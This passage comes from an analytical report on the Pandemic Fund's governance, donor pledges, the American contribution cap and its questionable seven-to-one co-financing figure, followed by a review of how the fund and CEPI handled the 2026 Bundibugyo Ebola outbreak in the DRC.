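3. The secretariat, the fund's staff office, invites proposals from countries and regional bodies. Each proposal has to name at least one approved agency.
4. A technical panel of up to 20 experts scores the proposals.
5. The governing board decides which ones to fund.
6. The Bank transfers the money to the agency, which carries out the project with the government and reports on it every year.

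The secretariat's staff are World Bank employees or on loan from WHO. But as trustee, the Bank has no vote on the board and can't choose the projects. Its responsibility ends when it transfers the money to an agency, according to the glossary in the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). Donors therefore can't hold the trustee to account if an agency manages a project badly.

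But the Bank is also one of the approved agencies. By 30 June 2025 the board had approved $826 million for projects, of which $147 million, or 18%, was for the Bank to manage.

WHO's position is stronger still, because it is the fund's technical lead, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Governance Documents*, and in 2023 a senior WHO official chaired the technical panel. WHO was also due to receive $397 million of the project money, or 48%. A reasonable explanation is that disease surveillance is a large part of its normal work and it already has offices in many of the countries that apply. Even so, WHO helps to judge proposals while having an interest in those that name it as the agency. The fund's rules require people with a conflict of interest to disclose it and stay out of the decision, but this works better for individuals than for an institution involved at several stages.

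This structure spares the fund from building its own network of country offices, but it has to pay the agencies fees. The Pandemic Fund (2026) advertises operating costs of "only 0.45% of cumulative contributions". That figure seems to compare one year's costs with several years of contributions, because the trustee transferred $11.4 million for administration in the year to June 2025, or 0.43% of all the money pledged by then. From the fund's start to that date, the board had approved $40 million for administration and $59 million in agency fees, together about 11% of everything it had approved. That share is more useful to a donor than the 0.45% figure, and it is not extravagant for a young fund.

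### The 21 votes

The governing board has 21 voting members. The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* gave these seats in late 2025:

| Group | Votes | How they share the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 9 | The United States, the European Commission, Germany and Italy have one each. The other five belong to groups, such as Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom |
| Recipient governments | 9 | By region, with members such as Senegal, Bangladesh and the Philippines |
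| Civil society organisations | 2 | One for richer countries and one for poorer countries |
| Foundations | 1 | One seat for all of them |

A former Indonesian finance minister and Rwanda's health minister co-chair the board. Donors and recipients overlap more than the table shows. India and Indonesia, for instance, share a donor seat but can also apply for grants.

Under the early proposals, in June 2022, civil society groups expected observer places at most, and some warned that donors would have more power than recipients. Some low- and middle-income governments, advocates and civil society groups pushed for places on the board, and the United States backed them. Civil society got its two seats "after heavy lobbying", according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*.

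Lobbying also changed the list of agencies. The Bank's standard rules covered development banks, the International Monetary Fund and UN agencies. The United States and other founding donors wanted to add CEPI, Gavi and the Global Fund, and all three were on the list by 2023. Reynolds had also suggested adding civil society organisations and regional bodies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, but none was among the first 13 agencies.

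American support mattered in both cases, and the United States was also the largest donor. It is hard to tell whether the campaigners would have won the seats without that support.

The Pandemic Fund's board formally gives recipients far more say than CEPI's board, which reserves no seats for them. Donor governments hold only nine of the 21 votes, so the other members could together outvote them on a simple majority. But a donor that dislikes the board's decisions can decline to pledge again, and a recipient has no equivalent threat. KFF raises the opposite concern, that recipient governments help decide on grants from which they may benefit. A different problem for the two civil society members is that each has to represent organisations across about half the world.

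A donor's voting power in the Pandemic Fund depends very little on how much it pledges. The United States pledged 42% of the donor total and has one vote. The three contributing foundations pledged 1.4% and share one vote, which gives them about 30 times as many votes per dollar pledged. CEPI, which relied far more on foundation money, also gives foundations a single seat.

The foundations' seat had no named holder on the late 2025 list. This probably means little, because the name for Italy's main seat was also still pending.

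### Who has paid

By 30 June 2025, donors had pledged $2,672 million to the Pandemic Fund. They had signed agreements for $2,255 million of that and paid $1,732 million in cash.

| Contributor | Pledged, including signed agreements | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,117 million | $700 million |
| European Commission | $482 million | $248 million |
| Germany | $176 million | $176 million |
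| Italy | $164 million | $106 million |
| Japan | $120 million | $100 million |
| 20 other governments | $576 million | $367 million |
| Three foundations | $37 million | $36 million |

The Gates Foundation gave $15 million and Wellcome gave £10 million (about $12 million). The Rockefeller Foundation promised $10 million and had paid most of it. KFF reported $15 million from Rockefeller in 2023, but the trustee's accounts are the better source.

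The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2024) shows that none of these three amounts had changed in a year. The foundations' share of the total fell from 1.9% to 1.4% because governments promised more. The fund calls its first $2 billion "seed capital", an odd term given that governments supplied about 98% of the money and no other type of funder was waiting to take over.

By June 2025 the fund had earned $169 million in investment income, over four times what foundations had contributed. Only the United States, the European Commission and Germany had put in more cash. The investment income is so large because money came in much faster than it went out. At the end of June 2023 the fund held over $1.1 billion and had not yet sent any money to projects. Two years later it held $1.6 billion, of which $640 million was waiting to go to approved work and $975 million was uncommitted.

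### The second fundraising round

In July 2024 the fund set out to raise at least $2 billion more. The United States opened the round by pledging up to $667 million, a third of the target, "subject to Congressional appropriations" (Ravelo 2024, *US pledges $667M to the Pandemic Fund*). Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen asked every other donor to double its first pledge.

At a pledging event in Brazil that October, the Pandemic Fund (2024) announced $982 million in new commitments from ten countries, but not all of it was new. The $667 million from the United States included $250 million that it had promised in May 2023 and had not signed an agreement for by June 2024. The trustee's accounts show this overlap, since the American total rose by only $417 million, from $700 million to $1,117 million. The Fund also counted Italy among the ten countries and included about $100 million from it, although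 Italy had only announced that it intended to pledge. Without these two amounts, the event produced about $630 million in new pledges.

The campaign continued until spring 2025. By the end of June, total pledges had risen by $734 million in a year, which is 37% of the target. Exchange rates accounted for a little of the increase. Donors other than the United States had added about $317 million, or 16% of the target.

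India, South Korea, Norway, Singapore and Spain at least doubled their totals, as Yellen had asked. Italy added €50 million, half of what it had indicated. The European Commission, France, Indonesia and South Africa had expressed strong support in Brazil but had added nothing by June. Canada and Brazil had signalled that new pledges were coming but had not made any.

A group of philanthropies also issued a joint statement at the event, aiming to pledge at least $100 million. Eight months later, no new foundation appeared in the accounts and the three existing ones had promised nothing more. In June 2026 the Pandemic Fund had 28 contributors, the same number as a year before, although pledges had grown to nearly $3 billion. So probably no new foundation has joined, but one of the original three may have increased its gift since those accounts.

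### The unsigned American pledge

At the end of June 2025, the United States was the only contributor with a pledge not yet turned into a signed agreement. It had signed and paid the $250 million from 2023, which left $417 million outstanding.

It is unclear whether the United States has signed or paid any of the $417 million since then. In February 2026, President Trump signed a spending law whose explanatory statement includes money for the fund "consistent with the fiscal year 2024 level", according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). The 2024 statement mentioned a contribution but gave no amount, so that wording doesn't establish how much Congress intended. Money that Congress appropriates also may not be paid. The World Health Summit's *"America First" Global Health Strategy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined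 to spend some of the money appropriated for foreign aid.

The United States has also left WHO, which complicates its pledge. WHO was due to receive nearly half of the Pandemic Fund's project money approved by June 2025. Any further American payment would go into a common pool, so officials could not reserve it for other agencies. But the United States kept its seat on the fund's board after the change of administration, with a State Department official as its main representative, and Congress has kept the fund in its plans.

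The one-third limit in American law is a further obstacle. It works as a matching condition, because the United States can give at most $1 for every $2 from everyone else:

US contribution ≤ (contributions from all other donors) / 2

Other donors had signed agreements for $1,555 million by June 2025, which would allow the United States to give half that, about $777 million in total. It had already given $700 million, so it could add only about $77 million of the outstanding $417 million. For the United States to give the full $1,117 million, the other donors' total would have to reach $2,234 million, about $680 million more than they had signed for.

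These figures assume that the limit applies to signed agreements and covers every American contribution, including the early ones. If it applies to cash received, the United States was already over the limit, having supplied 40% of the total. A similar law limits American contributions to the Global Fund to 33%, and KFF reports that no administration makes a payment that would exceed it. The Pandemic Fund's $2 billion target would have fitted the limit, with $667 million from the United States and $1,333 million from others, but the others contributed far less than that.

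Losing the $417 million would hurt the fund but not close it. Signed contributions and interest came to about $2.4 billion by June 2025, and the board had approved $925 million of spending. A third round of grants has since used roughly another $500 million. That leaves about $1 billion, plus whatever other donors have added, which is enough for two more rounds of a similar size. The bigger danger is that the next fundraising round may not have a large American pledge to start it off.

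### What the foundations contributed

Foundations had much less to do with starting the Pandemic Fund than with starting CEPI. On the public record, governments clearly led: the G20 appointed the panel, finance ministers agreed to support the fund, and the United States committed its first $250 million in September 2021. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome had both pledged by June 2022, before the World Bank's board approved the fund, and the World Bank lists all three foundations as founding contributors.

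The foundations' part in the design is harder to trace. The fund consulted its donors, presumably including the foundations, as well as civil society groups and governments that might apply for grants. The foundations also got a vote on the board, which gave them a say in priorities and grants. The public accounts don't link any particular feature of the fund to a foundation, whereas CEPI's contracts show the influence of Gates and Wellcome. Technical advice came mainly through WHO and the expert panel. Nonprofits such as the Pandemic Action Network did much of the visible advocacy. The philanthropies' joint statement in 2024 was also advocacy, but it has produced little money so far.

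None of the three foundations appears to have explained publicly why its gift was so small. Gates and Wellcome were not short of money for pandemic preparedness, since each pledged at least ten times as much to CEPI in the same year.

The type of work may be one reason. A foundation can stop paying for a vaccine trial when it ends, but a disease surveillance network needs salaries and supplies every year. Few foundations want to take on a permanent bill that a health ministry would normally pay. The sums are also much larger than a foundation could cover, and if foundations had offered to pay a large share, governments would have had a reason to give less.

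The fund's rules also give a foundation little reason to offer more. All foundations share one vote whether they give $37 million or $370 million, and none can direct its money to a particular country or project. A small gift is enough to show support and earn a place in the discussion. When the fund asked for more money in 2024, it had about $1 billion uncommitted, so a foundation could reasonably conclude that its money would do more good elsewhere.

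The limit on American contributions is an argument for foundations to give more. Foundation money counts towards the other donors' total, so the $100 million that philanthropies hoped to raise would have allowed the United States to give another $50 million. Few grants to a charity come with a 50% match from a government. But the match depends on the United States wanting to give up to the limit, and the philanthropies made their statement five days before the 2024 presidential election, which could change whether it did.

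## What the Pandemic Fund's grants bring in

The Pandemic Fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants by February 2026, and it credits them with bringing in another $10.1 billion, about $7 for every $1 granted. Development banks, recipient governments and others promised roughly that much, but the fund's rules let them count money they already planned to spend. By mid-2025, they had paid out only about a third of what they promised in the first two rounds. Nobody knows how much extra money the grants brought in, but it is probably far less than $7 per grant dollar.

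### One grant, from application to spending

Togo applied in the first round, which closed in May 2023. Its partner agencies were WHO, UNICEF and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Pandemic Fund's *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2024), its first progress report, gives three budget lines for the project:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund grant | $13.87 million |
| Co-financing, from agencies, development banks and other outside partners | $2.90 million |
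| Co-investment, from Togo itself | $2.18 million |

The fund received 179 applications in that round, and 135 went to its expert panel. Each of these had two reviewers instead of the intended three, according to an outside evaluation published by the Pandemic Fund (2023). Each reviewer had three weeks to score about 14 proposals. The panel then met for four days and recommended 49 for funding. In July the board chose 19, including Togo's.

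The vote did not release any money straight away. The agencies had six months to get approval from their own governing bodies, and the first request for a transfer to any project came on 31 January 2024. By the end of June, the Togo project had trained 30 volunteers, mostly civil protection workers, and given them raincoats, boots and torches. Togo had also set up infection-control committees in regional hospitals.

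Other projects were also slow to start. Agencies reported that by June 2024 they had received $123 million for the first round and spent $14.55 million of it on project activities. The World Bank, as trustee, recorded only about $96 million in transfers by then, including agency fees. Almost a year after the board's vote, agencies had spent about 4% of the round's money on activities.

### Three rounds of grants

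| Round | Requested | Awarded | Projects | Other money promised per $1 of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.56 billion | $338 million | 19 | $6.4 |
| September–October 2024 | $4.59 billion | $547 million | 28 | $7.3 |
| February 2026 | Probably under $2.6 billion | About $500 million | 20 | About $8 |

Applicants have asked for more than six times the money available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026). Requests in the first two rounds totaled $7.15 billion. If requests across all three rounds were between six and seven times the $1.4 billion awarded, third-round requests were at most about $2.6 billion, well below those in the second round.

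Demand for grants clearly exceeds supply, but the "six times" figure is a poor measure of need because requesting a grant takes little effort. In the first round, a country could submit several proposals. The figure of over $7 billion that circulated in 2023 presumably came from the roughly 600 non-binding expressions of interest. The second round allowed only one single-country proposal per country, for up to $25 million.

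### How the fund counts other money

A nine-person working group drew up the first definitions of co-financing and co-investment. Its members included officials from Italy, Norway and the United States, and a representative of the Rockefeller Foundation. This is one of the few cases where a foundation visibly helped shape the fund's design.

The group wanted co-financing to attract "new, additional resources over time". But the Pandemic Fund's *Guiding Principles on Co-financing, Co-investment, and Country Ownership* (2023) also encouraged applicants to combine their grants with existing projects and development bank loans, and suggested scoring proposals higher if they did. The group warned applicants about double counting and "repurposing of other funds", but gave the panel no test for either.

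The rules for the third round, in the Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note for Applicants on the Third Call for Proposals* (2025), are more explicit:

- Co-financing can be new money or "re-programmed/restructured" money.
- Staff time, training and equipment count as well as cash.
- All of a partner's co-financing counts, even if the partner will spend some of it after the three-year grant ends.
- The fund aims for $5 of co-financing and $4 of co-investment per $1 of grant. It sets no minimum, but both amounts affect a proposal's score.
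- Partners that provide co-financing must attach letters of commitment.

An applicant therefore has good reason to list every related programme it can find. The letters make the promises more credible, but they do not show that a partner would have spent less without the grant. The fund calculates its 7 to 1 figure by adding up the promises in successful proposals. In a footnote to its first progress report, it acknowledges that it assumes everyone will keep them.

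Development banks provided about $4 of every $7 the grants brought in, according to Devex's *A new model for funding global health takes shape*. That is nearly all of the co-financing in the first two rounds. Much of it is presumably loans. Because the recipient country has to repay these, the fund is counting some of that country's own future spending as outside help.

### Taking out the relabelled money

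Suppose a country wins a $20 million grant. Its government adds $20 million and UN agencies add $10 million. A development bank was already planning to lend the country $110 million for clinics and laboratories, and the application lists that loan as co-financing.

Reported ratio: (20 + 10 + 110) / 20 = 7

Ratio without the loan: (20 + 10) / 20 = 1.5

If the grant persuaded the bank to add $10 million for disease surveillance to its loan, that part is additional and the ratio is 2. The other $100 million would have arrived anyway. Some of the government's $20 million may not be additional either, because it could include the salaries of people it already employed.

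Listing the loan can be legitimate. When the fund was being designed, the Center for Global Development recommended that it favour countries with a health loan already in the pipeline and use its grants to make preparedness a higher priority for governments. A small grant that improves a large loan could be excellent value, but the size of the loan doesn't measure the improvement.

The fund's headline figures do not separate new money from old. Its project list shows that the ratio of co-financing to grants depends on a few very large projects. In the first round, projects in Central Asia, Cambodia, the Amazon basin and India accounted for 85% of all co-financing, and without them the ratio falls from 6.4 to 1.9. The World Bank was a partner agency in all four. The median project had about $2 of promised co-financing for every $1 of grant, and Togo's had 37 cents.

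The second round was similar. One project in the Philippines accounted for almost half of the co-financing, and Tunisia accounted for 41% of the co-investment. Without those two and a large project covering eight Asian countries, the ratio falls from 7.3 to 2.5. Tunisia promised $871 million, or about $70 per person, alongside a $25 million grant. The grant probably prompted only a small part of that commitment.

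Removing the largest projects is only a rough test, since some of the big loans may be new and some of the smaller sums may not be. Still, one would expect a few very large entries if partners listed whole programmes they were already running.

The targets could also distort who gets grants. In the first round, higher-income countries and multi-country projects had a combined ratio of 8.7, well above the average. Nepal and Zambia, like Togo, promised less than $1 for every $1 of grant. A board that tried to maximise the ratio would favour countries with large loans and healthy budgets, and those countries often don't have the weakest laboratories.

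The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has more experience with this problem. Its Independent Evaluation Office summarises two studies. Kotchen and Negi (2019) found that the GEF's emphasis on co-financing favoured larger climate projects run by development banks, although co-financing may also have improved performance. Kotchen and Vogt (2023) suggested that aiming for high co-financing ratios could direct money to projects that offer less value.

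### What had been paid by mid-2025

The fund's executive head, Basu (2026), in *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats*, gives the shares of co-financing and co-investment that partners had paid out by mid-2025. Applied to the promises made in the first two rounds, they produce these amounts:

| Money | Promised or approved | Paid out by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund grants, without agency fees | $826 million | $225 million (27%) |
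| Co-financing | $3.68 billion | About $1.66 billion (45%) |
| Co-investment | $2.46 billion | About $0.53 billion (21.5%) |

Partners had therefore paid out about $2.2 billion, or $2.50 for each dollar of grants awarded. Basu calls this "strong early momentum" and points out that most first-round projects were only halfway through and second-round projects were just starting. Since most of the co-investment came from the second round, the low share paid out by then is not very surprising.

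More oddly, co-financing moved faster than the fund's own grants. The $225 million is what the trustee had transferred to agencies, which had presumably spent less than that on projects. If the grants had prompted the co-financing, it would probably have arrived at about the same time or later. The simplest explanation is that much of the co-financing came from programmes already under way.

It is also doubtful whether all the money donors pay into the fund is additional. At least some of the government money was not new, since early American payments came partly from USAID's existing health budget. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund gets a new name and two new co-chairs* reports that Basu insisted "This is new money" and noted that some of the philanthropic funding was new.

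### The results the fund reports

By June 2025, projects in the first two rounds had trained more than 140,000 health workers, nearly 90,000 of them community health workers. They had also strengthened over 12,000 health facilities and upgraded or established about 350 laboratories. The fund says these figures are a sample from some of its projects, so the totals may be higher. Partners were also paying for much of the same work, so the fund can't take credit for all of it.

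The most useful measure is 7-1-7, a set of targets for how quickly a country handles an outbreak. The country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the early steps of its response within another seven days. Missing any one target counts as a failure. These targets measure whether a country can act quickly in an outbreak, which is the purpose of preparedness, whereas counting trained workers mostly measures activity.

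The fund reports that countries met all three targets in 52% of 31 tracked outbreaks, up from 14% in its previous report. The earlier figure is a poor baseline because the first progress report lists only five reviews, from three countries, and one of those was a simulation. Burkina Faso met the targets for a dengue outbreak. Yemen detected a cholera outbreak in three days but took 11 to respond, and Zambia needed 26 days to detect anthrax.

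One success in five is 20%, not 14%, so the fund may have counted one in seven, which is 14%. If countries were equally likely to meet the targets in both periods, and met them in 16 of the 31 later outbreaks, the earlier group would still have at most one success about 21% of the time with five reviews and about 8% of the time with seven. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of an improvement, though it may well be real.

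The tracked outbreaks are also not a random sample, because countries don't review every outbreak and can't review undetected ones. Several countries may have improved for reasons unrelated to the grants, such as equipment and training left over from COVID-19.

Basu gives the fund too much credit for Rwanda's low death rate from Marburg virus in 2024, 22.7% of cases. The board approved Rwanda's grant on 19 September, about a week before Rwanda declared the outbreak, so the grant can have paid for very little of the preparation. Basu also compares the rate with a historical average of over 85%, but WHO usually puts the average at around 50%. Avian influenza in Togo is a more plausible example of the fund's effect. Togo detected the disease's return within four days in early 2025, after about a year of work under its grant.

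We can't tell from these figures how much difference the grants made, because there is no comparison group. The first round could provide one. The panel recommended 49 proposals and the board funded 19, so at least 30 recommended proposals received nothing in that round. An evaluator could compare detection times in the countries behind those proposals with detection times in the funded countries. Some of the unfunded countries probably won grants later, which would limit the comparison to a year or so, but it would still be far better than the present evidence.

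### Outside reviews and the 2026 reforms

The fund hired Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to review its first year. The consultants interviewed more than 150 people, surveyed applicants and compared the fund with six others. Their summary, the Pandemic Fund's *Stocktaking Review* (2023), strongly praises how quickly the fund started and the quality of the proposals. It also lists unanswered questions, including how to ensure additionality and set priorities. BCG finished in October 2023, before any project had received money, so it could judge only the process.

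BCG's separate evaluation of the expert panel, from that December, is more critical. It found that reviewers had too little time and that the panel had no way to adjust for strict and lenient scoring. Each proposal had two reviewers, so whether a country was recommended could depend on which reviewers it was assigned. The panel also lacked expertise in health finance and in running projects.

Almost all interviewees complained that chairing the panel gave WHO an advantage over other agencies. WHO was a partner agency in 15 of the 19 winning projects, but it may have been in a similar share of the losing ones, so the figure alone doesn't show bias. BCG found that the panel had followed its conflict-of-interest rules. However, the other funds BCG examined often bar employees of partner agencies from leading their panels. BCG recommended changing WHO's role or explaining the safeguards better.

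Before the second round, the fund gave applicants and reviewers more time, set maximum grant sizes, capped agencies' administrative fees at 7% in most cases, and let the panel ask applicants for clarification. These changes dealt with the application process and did not resolve the question of additionality.

There appears to have been no later independent evaluation of what the grants achieved. The fund wrote the subsequent progress reports itself. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) repeats the fund's leverage figure without testing it. The panel, which had earlier reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, was more concerned about whether the fund could survive without the money the United States had promised.

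The strongest outside criticism is that the grants are too small. The Center for Global Development's *Aligning the Pandemic Fund and the Resilience and Sustainability Facility* calculates that grants from the first two rounds averaged $0.39 per person in the countries covered, perhaps enough for a basic surveillance system but not for laboratories and staff as well. It adds that co-investment is mostly in kind, so the total may overstate the money available.

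The average makes the grants look a little too small because it includes the whole population of very large countries such as India. Togo's grant comes to about $1.50 per person, but over three years that is only 50 cents a year, so the criticism holds for Togo too. By contrast, an International Monetary Fund facility that can lend for pandemic preparedness had committed over $17 per person to its borrowers, but none of its programmes included conditions on preparedness at the time.

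In March 2026 the board announced reforms that address some of these points. The fund will use a new tool to direct money to the countries most at risk, accept applications over longer periods, and simplify the forms. It is also upgrading its systems for tracking results. The fourth round opened in April as a pilot for the highest-risk countries. By then the fund had adopted faster procedures for emergencies.

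Directing grants by risk should help countries like Togo that can't offer large loans alongside their proposals. It may also lower the ratio, which would be a good sign if the money reaches places with weaker surveillance. However, the Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note for Applicants of the Fourth Call to Proposals* (2026) still lists attracting outside money as a key principle, and the announced reforms do not include publishing a separate total for new money. The fund could produce one fairly easily by asking each partner when it first approved the money and what it would have done without the grant. The answers would be imperfect because partners also like to appear generous, but approval dates are easy to check.

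## The 2026 Ebola outbreak as a test of both funds

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) reported an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There is still no licensed vaccine for the virus. CEPI helped get a new vaccine into human trials in about two months but missed its goal of having one ready within 100 days. The Pandemic Fund offered up to $220.6 million within three weeks, most of it money it had already awarded for other work. It is unclear how much of that money reached the response.

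### A late start

The first reports came from Ituri, a province in the eastern DRC. By 16 May, health authorities knew of hundreds of suspected cases and dozens of deaths, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits $15 Million to Support Ebola Response* (2026). Symptoms can take up to three weeks to appear, so the virus had probably been spreading for weeks. The DRC very probably missed the target of detecting an outbreak within seven days of its start.

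Confirmed cases quadrupled in six weeks, from 875 in mid-June to 3,605 on 30 July. Growth then slowed. WHO counted 5,794 cases in late August, and the total took about three months to double from there. The outbreak is still growing by hundreds of cases a week. It is the second-largest Ebola outbreak, after the West African epidemic of 2014–2016.

Uganda also had cases but contained them. It declared its outbreak over on 28 July, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths (Langtree, 2026, *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*).

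### CEPI's vaccine candidates

Before this outbreak, no vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus had entered human trials. This gap is awkward for CEPI, whose founders created it because Ebola vaccines had stalled before human trials. One possible reason for the gap is that the success of the vaccine against the Zaire strain made Ebola seem solved. Gouglas and colleagues left Ebola out of their 2018 cost estimate because of phase 2 results that were mainly for Zaire.

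CEPI now supports five candidates against Bundibugyo. The table shows four of them.

| Vaccine | CEPI's funding | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| ChAdOx1 BDBV, from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India | Part of more than $60 million announced in June | In an efficacy trial since 30 November |
| mRNA-1469, from Moderna | Part of the June total | Doses in the DRC, due to join the same trial |
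| A vaccine using rVSV, the technology behind the licensed Zaire vaccine | Part of the June total | Not yet in the efficacy trial |
| An MVA vaccine, from Minapharm of Egypt and its German subsidiary ProBioGen | Up to $16.5 million, announced on 27 August | Funded for preclinical work and phase 1 |

CEPI's June funding averages about $20 million for each of the first three technologies. Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking one candidate through phase 2a costs $31–68 million, so CEPI was funding only the start of development. CEPI aims to get at least two vaccines authorised for emergency use and approved by WHO for purchase by UN agencies, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

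Oxford's vaccine has the clearest link to CEPI's earlier grants. It uses the same chimpanzee virus as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine and Oxford's MERS vaccine, which CEPI funded from 2018. CEPI's link to Moderna is weaker, since CEPI paid the company only about $1 million in 2020 and others paid for most of the later work. Researchers had used the rVSV technology to make the Zaire vaccine before CEPI existed. Minapharm won its grant through an open call after the outbreak began.

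In June the rVSV vaccine had the strongest preclinical evidence, while Gavi described the data for the other two technologies as limited. WHO's independent advisers nevertheless recommended those two first for the efficacy trial. A funder that had backed only the rVSV vaccine would have had no vaccine specific to Bundibugyo in the trial by December, which is a good argument for CEPI's practice of backing several technologies.

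### The 100-day goal

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Counted from the DRC's report on 15 May, the deadline was 23 August.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 May | The DRC reports the outbreak |
| 17–21 | First week of June | CEPI announces its first grants |
| 60 | 14 July | News of the first human trial, of Oxford's vaccine |
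| 100 | 23 August | CEPI's target date |
| 164 | 26 October | The efficacy trial starts, with the Zaire vaccine |
| 199 | 30 November | Oxford's vaccine joins the efficacy trial |

Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026) confirms that CEPI helped pay for the vaccine's development. The vaccine reached a human trial quickly, in 60 days. Oxford took just under 15 weeks to reach the same point with its COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna took about nine weeks. This is decent evidence that using a familiar technology saves time, although the starting points differ a little.

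Most of the delay came afterwards, in the 139 days before anyone received Oxford's vaccine in a trial that could show whether it prevents the disease. Some of that time went into collecting safety and immune data, including from a second early trial. Oxford University's *Phase I clinical study of ChAdOx1 BDBV vaccine launches in Uganda* (2026) announced that trial in October.

The efficacy trial, Tumaini, was also slow to start. It combines phases 2 and 3 and can test several vaccines at once. The first was Ervebo, the licensed Zaire vaccine, which researchers hope also gives some protection against Bundibugyo. Ervebo needed no development, but the first participant did not receive it until day 164, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). Two weeks earlier, ethical and regulatory approval was still pending, according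 to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026).

CEPI's planners identified this problem in 2016, when they estimated that agreeing on trial designs and regulatory rules in advance would have saved six months in West Africa. CEPI pays for the Tumaini trial, but Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead it, and a trial in a conflict zone would be slow whoever led it. Still, faster vaccine design alone will not be enough to meet the 100-day goal.

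Manufacturing has gone better. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine for trials and wider use, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). If the vaccine works, the first batch will already be available for health workers. COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach their first authorisations, so a Bundibugyo vaccine authorised by next spring would be about as fast.

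### The arrangement with Gavi

CEPI's grants are the push funding in a joint arrangement with Gavi. Gavi's part is meant to reduce the risk that a company builds capacity for a vaccine nobody buys. Gavi committed $50 million, of which up to $40 million is for manufacturers of the leading candidates. The money comes from its First Response Fund, which Gavi describes as the only globally approved mechanism for financing large-scale production of vaccines still in development. Gavi and UNICEF also asked developers for their plans, according to UNICEF Canada's *UNICEF and Gavi launch call to manufacturers*. This request gives the buyers an idea of who could supply a vaccine and when, but doesn't commit anyone to buy one.

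Gavi listed the option of an advance purchase commitment, in which it promises to buy a set quantity if a vaccine succeeds. This would be much closer to true pull funding. The sums look adequate for an Ebola vaccine. In August Gavi (2026) provided $7 million for 70,000 doses of Ervebo, or $100 a dose, and at that price $40 million would buy 400,000 doses.

### The Pandemic Fund's emergency package

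The Pandemic Fund's board activated its emergency procedures at a special meeting, and announced the result on 2 June. allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) gives two parts:

- **Up to $175.7 million from active projects.** Countries including the DRC, South Sudan, Rwanda, Burundi and Kenya could redirect grants they already had.
- **Up to $44.9 million from projects in preparation.** The fund would speed up approval for Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo.

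About 80% of the package was therefore money the board had already awarded, and the rest was money it would probably have awarded later. All of it depended on requests from countries and regional bodies. The package let countries use money sooner or for a different purpose, but did not add $220.6 million to what they would eventually receive.

The fund probably had around $1 billion uncommitted, so it could presumably have offered new grants as well. Redirecting existing grants has the practical advantage that the agencies, agreements and bank transfers are already in place. The fund had this money to redirect only because its projects had been slow to spend it, which had weakened its ordinary grants.

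There appears to be no public account of how much of the $220.6 million countries requested, when the agencies received it or what they spent. The board's statement gives only maximum amounts. The Cooperator's *Africa CDC Welcomes US$220mln Pandemic Fund Support for Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak Response* (2026) reports the package alongside a $465 million response plan for the continent. The maximum equals 47% of that plan, but the fund may have paid a smaller share. Spending may also have been slow, since agencies had spent only about 4% of the first round's money on activities almost a year after the board's vote. The emergency procedures should be faster, and the fund could show whether they were by publishing the date of each transfer.

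### Whether earlier grants helped

A simple comparison of the DRC and Uganda is unfavourable to the Pandemic Fund. The DRC had an active Pandemic Fund project when the outbreak began, yet APA News reports that WHO's director-general blamed the rapid spread on delayed detection in the east. Uganda's project was still in preparation, and the country contained its cases within about ten weeks.

This is weak evidence of the grants' effect, because the two countries faced different tasks. Uganda had dealt with several earlier Ebola outbreaks and was looking for imported cases after the DRC had raised the alarm. The DRC had to notice an unfamiliar disease in a remote area with armed groups. The fund's first two rounds also averaged only 39 cents per person in the countries they covered, which was unlikely to transform surveillance in a country as large as the DRC. A fair test would compare detection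 times in districts with and without upgraded laboratories, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The Pandemic Fund's board noted that Bundibugyo had no rapid and reliable diagnostic test. Neither fund was well placed to develop one. The Pandemic Fund pays for laboratories and staff but not usually for research on new tests, and CEPI works mainly on vaccines. A better laboratory in Ituri would have been much more useful with a test it could run on site.

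### What foundations gave

The Gates Foundation announced $15 million on 24 May, a week after WHO declared the emergency. It gave $5 million each to Africa CDC, WHO's African office and WHO's headquarters, for needs such as cross-border surveillance, frontline operations and emergency supplies.

Governments and international bodies followed with larger sums. The UN's emergency fund set aside up to $60 million at the end of May and released $4 million of that for Uganda on 18 June (Xinhua's *UN allocates 4 mln USD to support Uganda's Ebola response* (2026)). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) made $107 million available, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). The African Development Bank approved $13 million, but $10 million of it came from the bank's existing projects in the DRC (SAnews' *AfDB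 approves $13m to support Ebola response* (2026)).

| Announced in 2026 | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Gates Foundation | $15 million |
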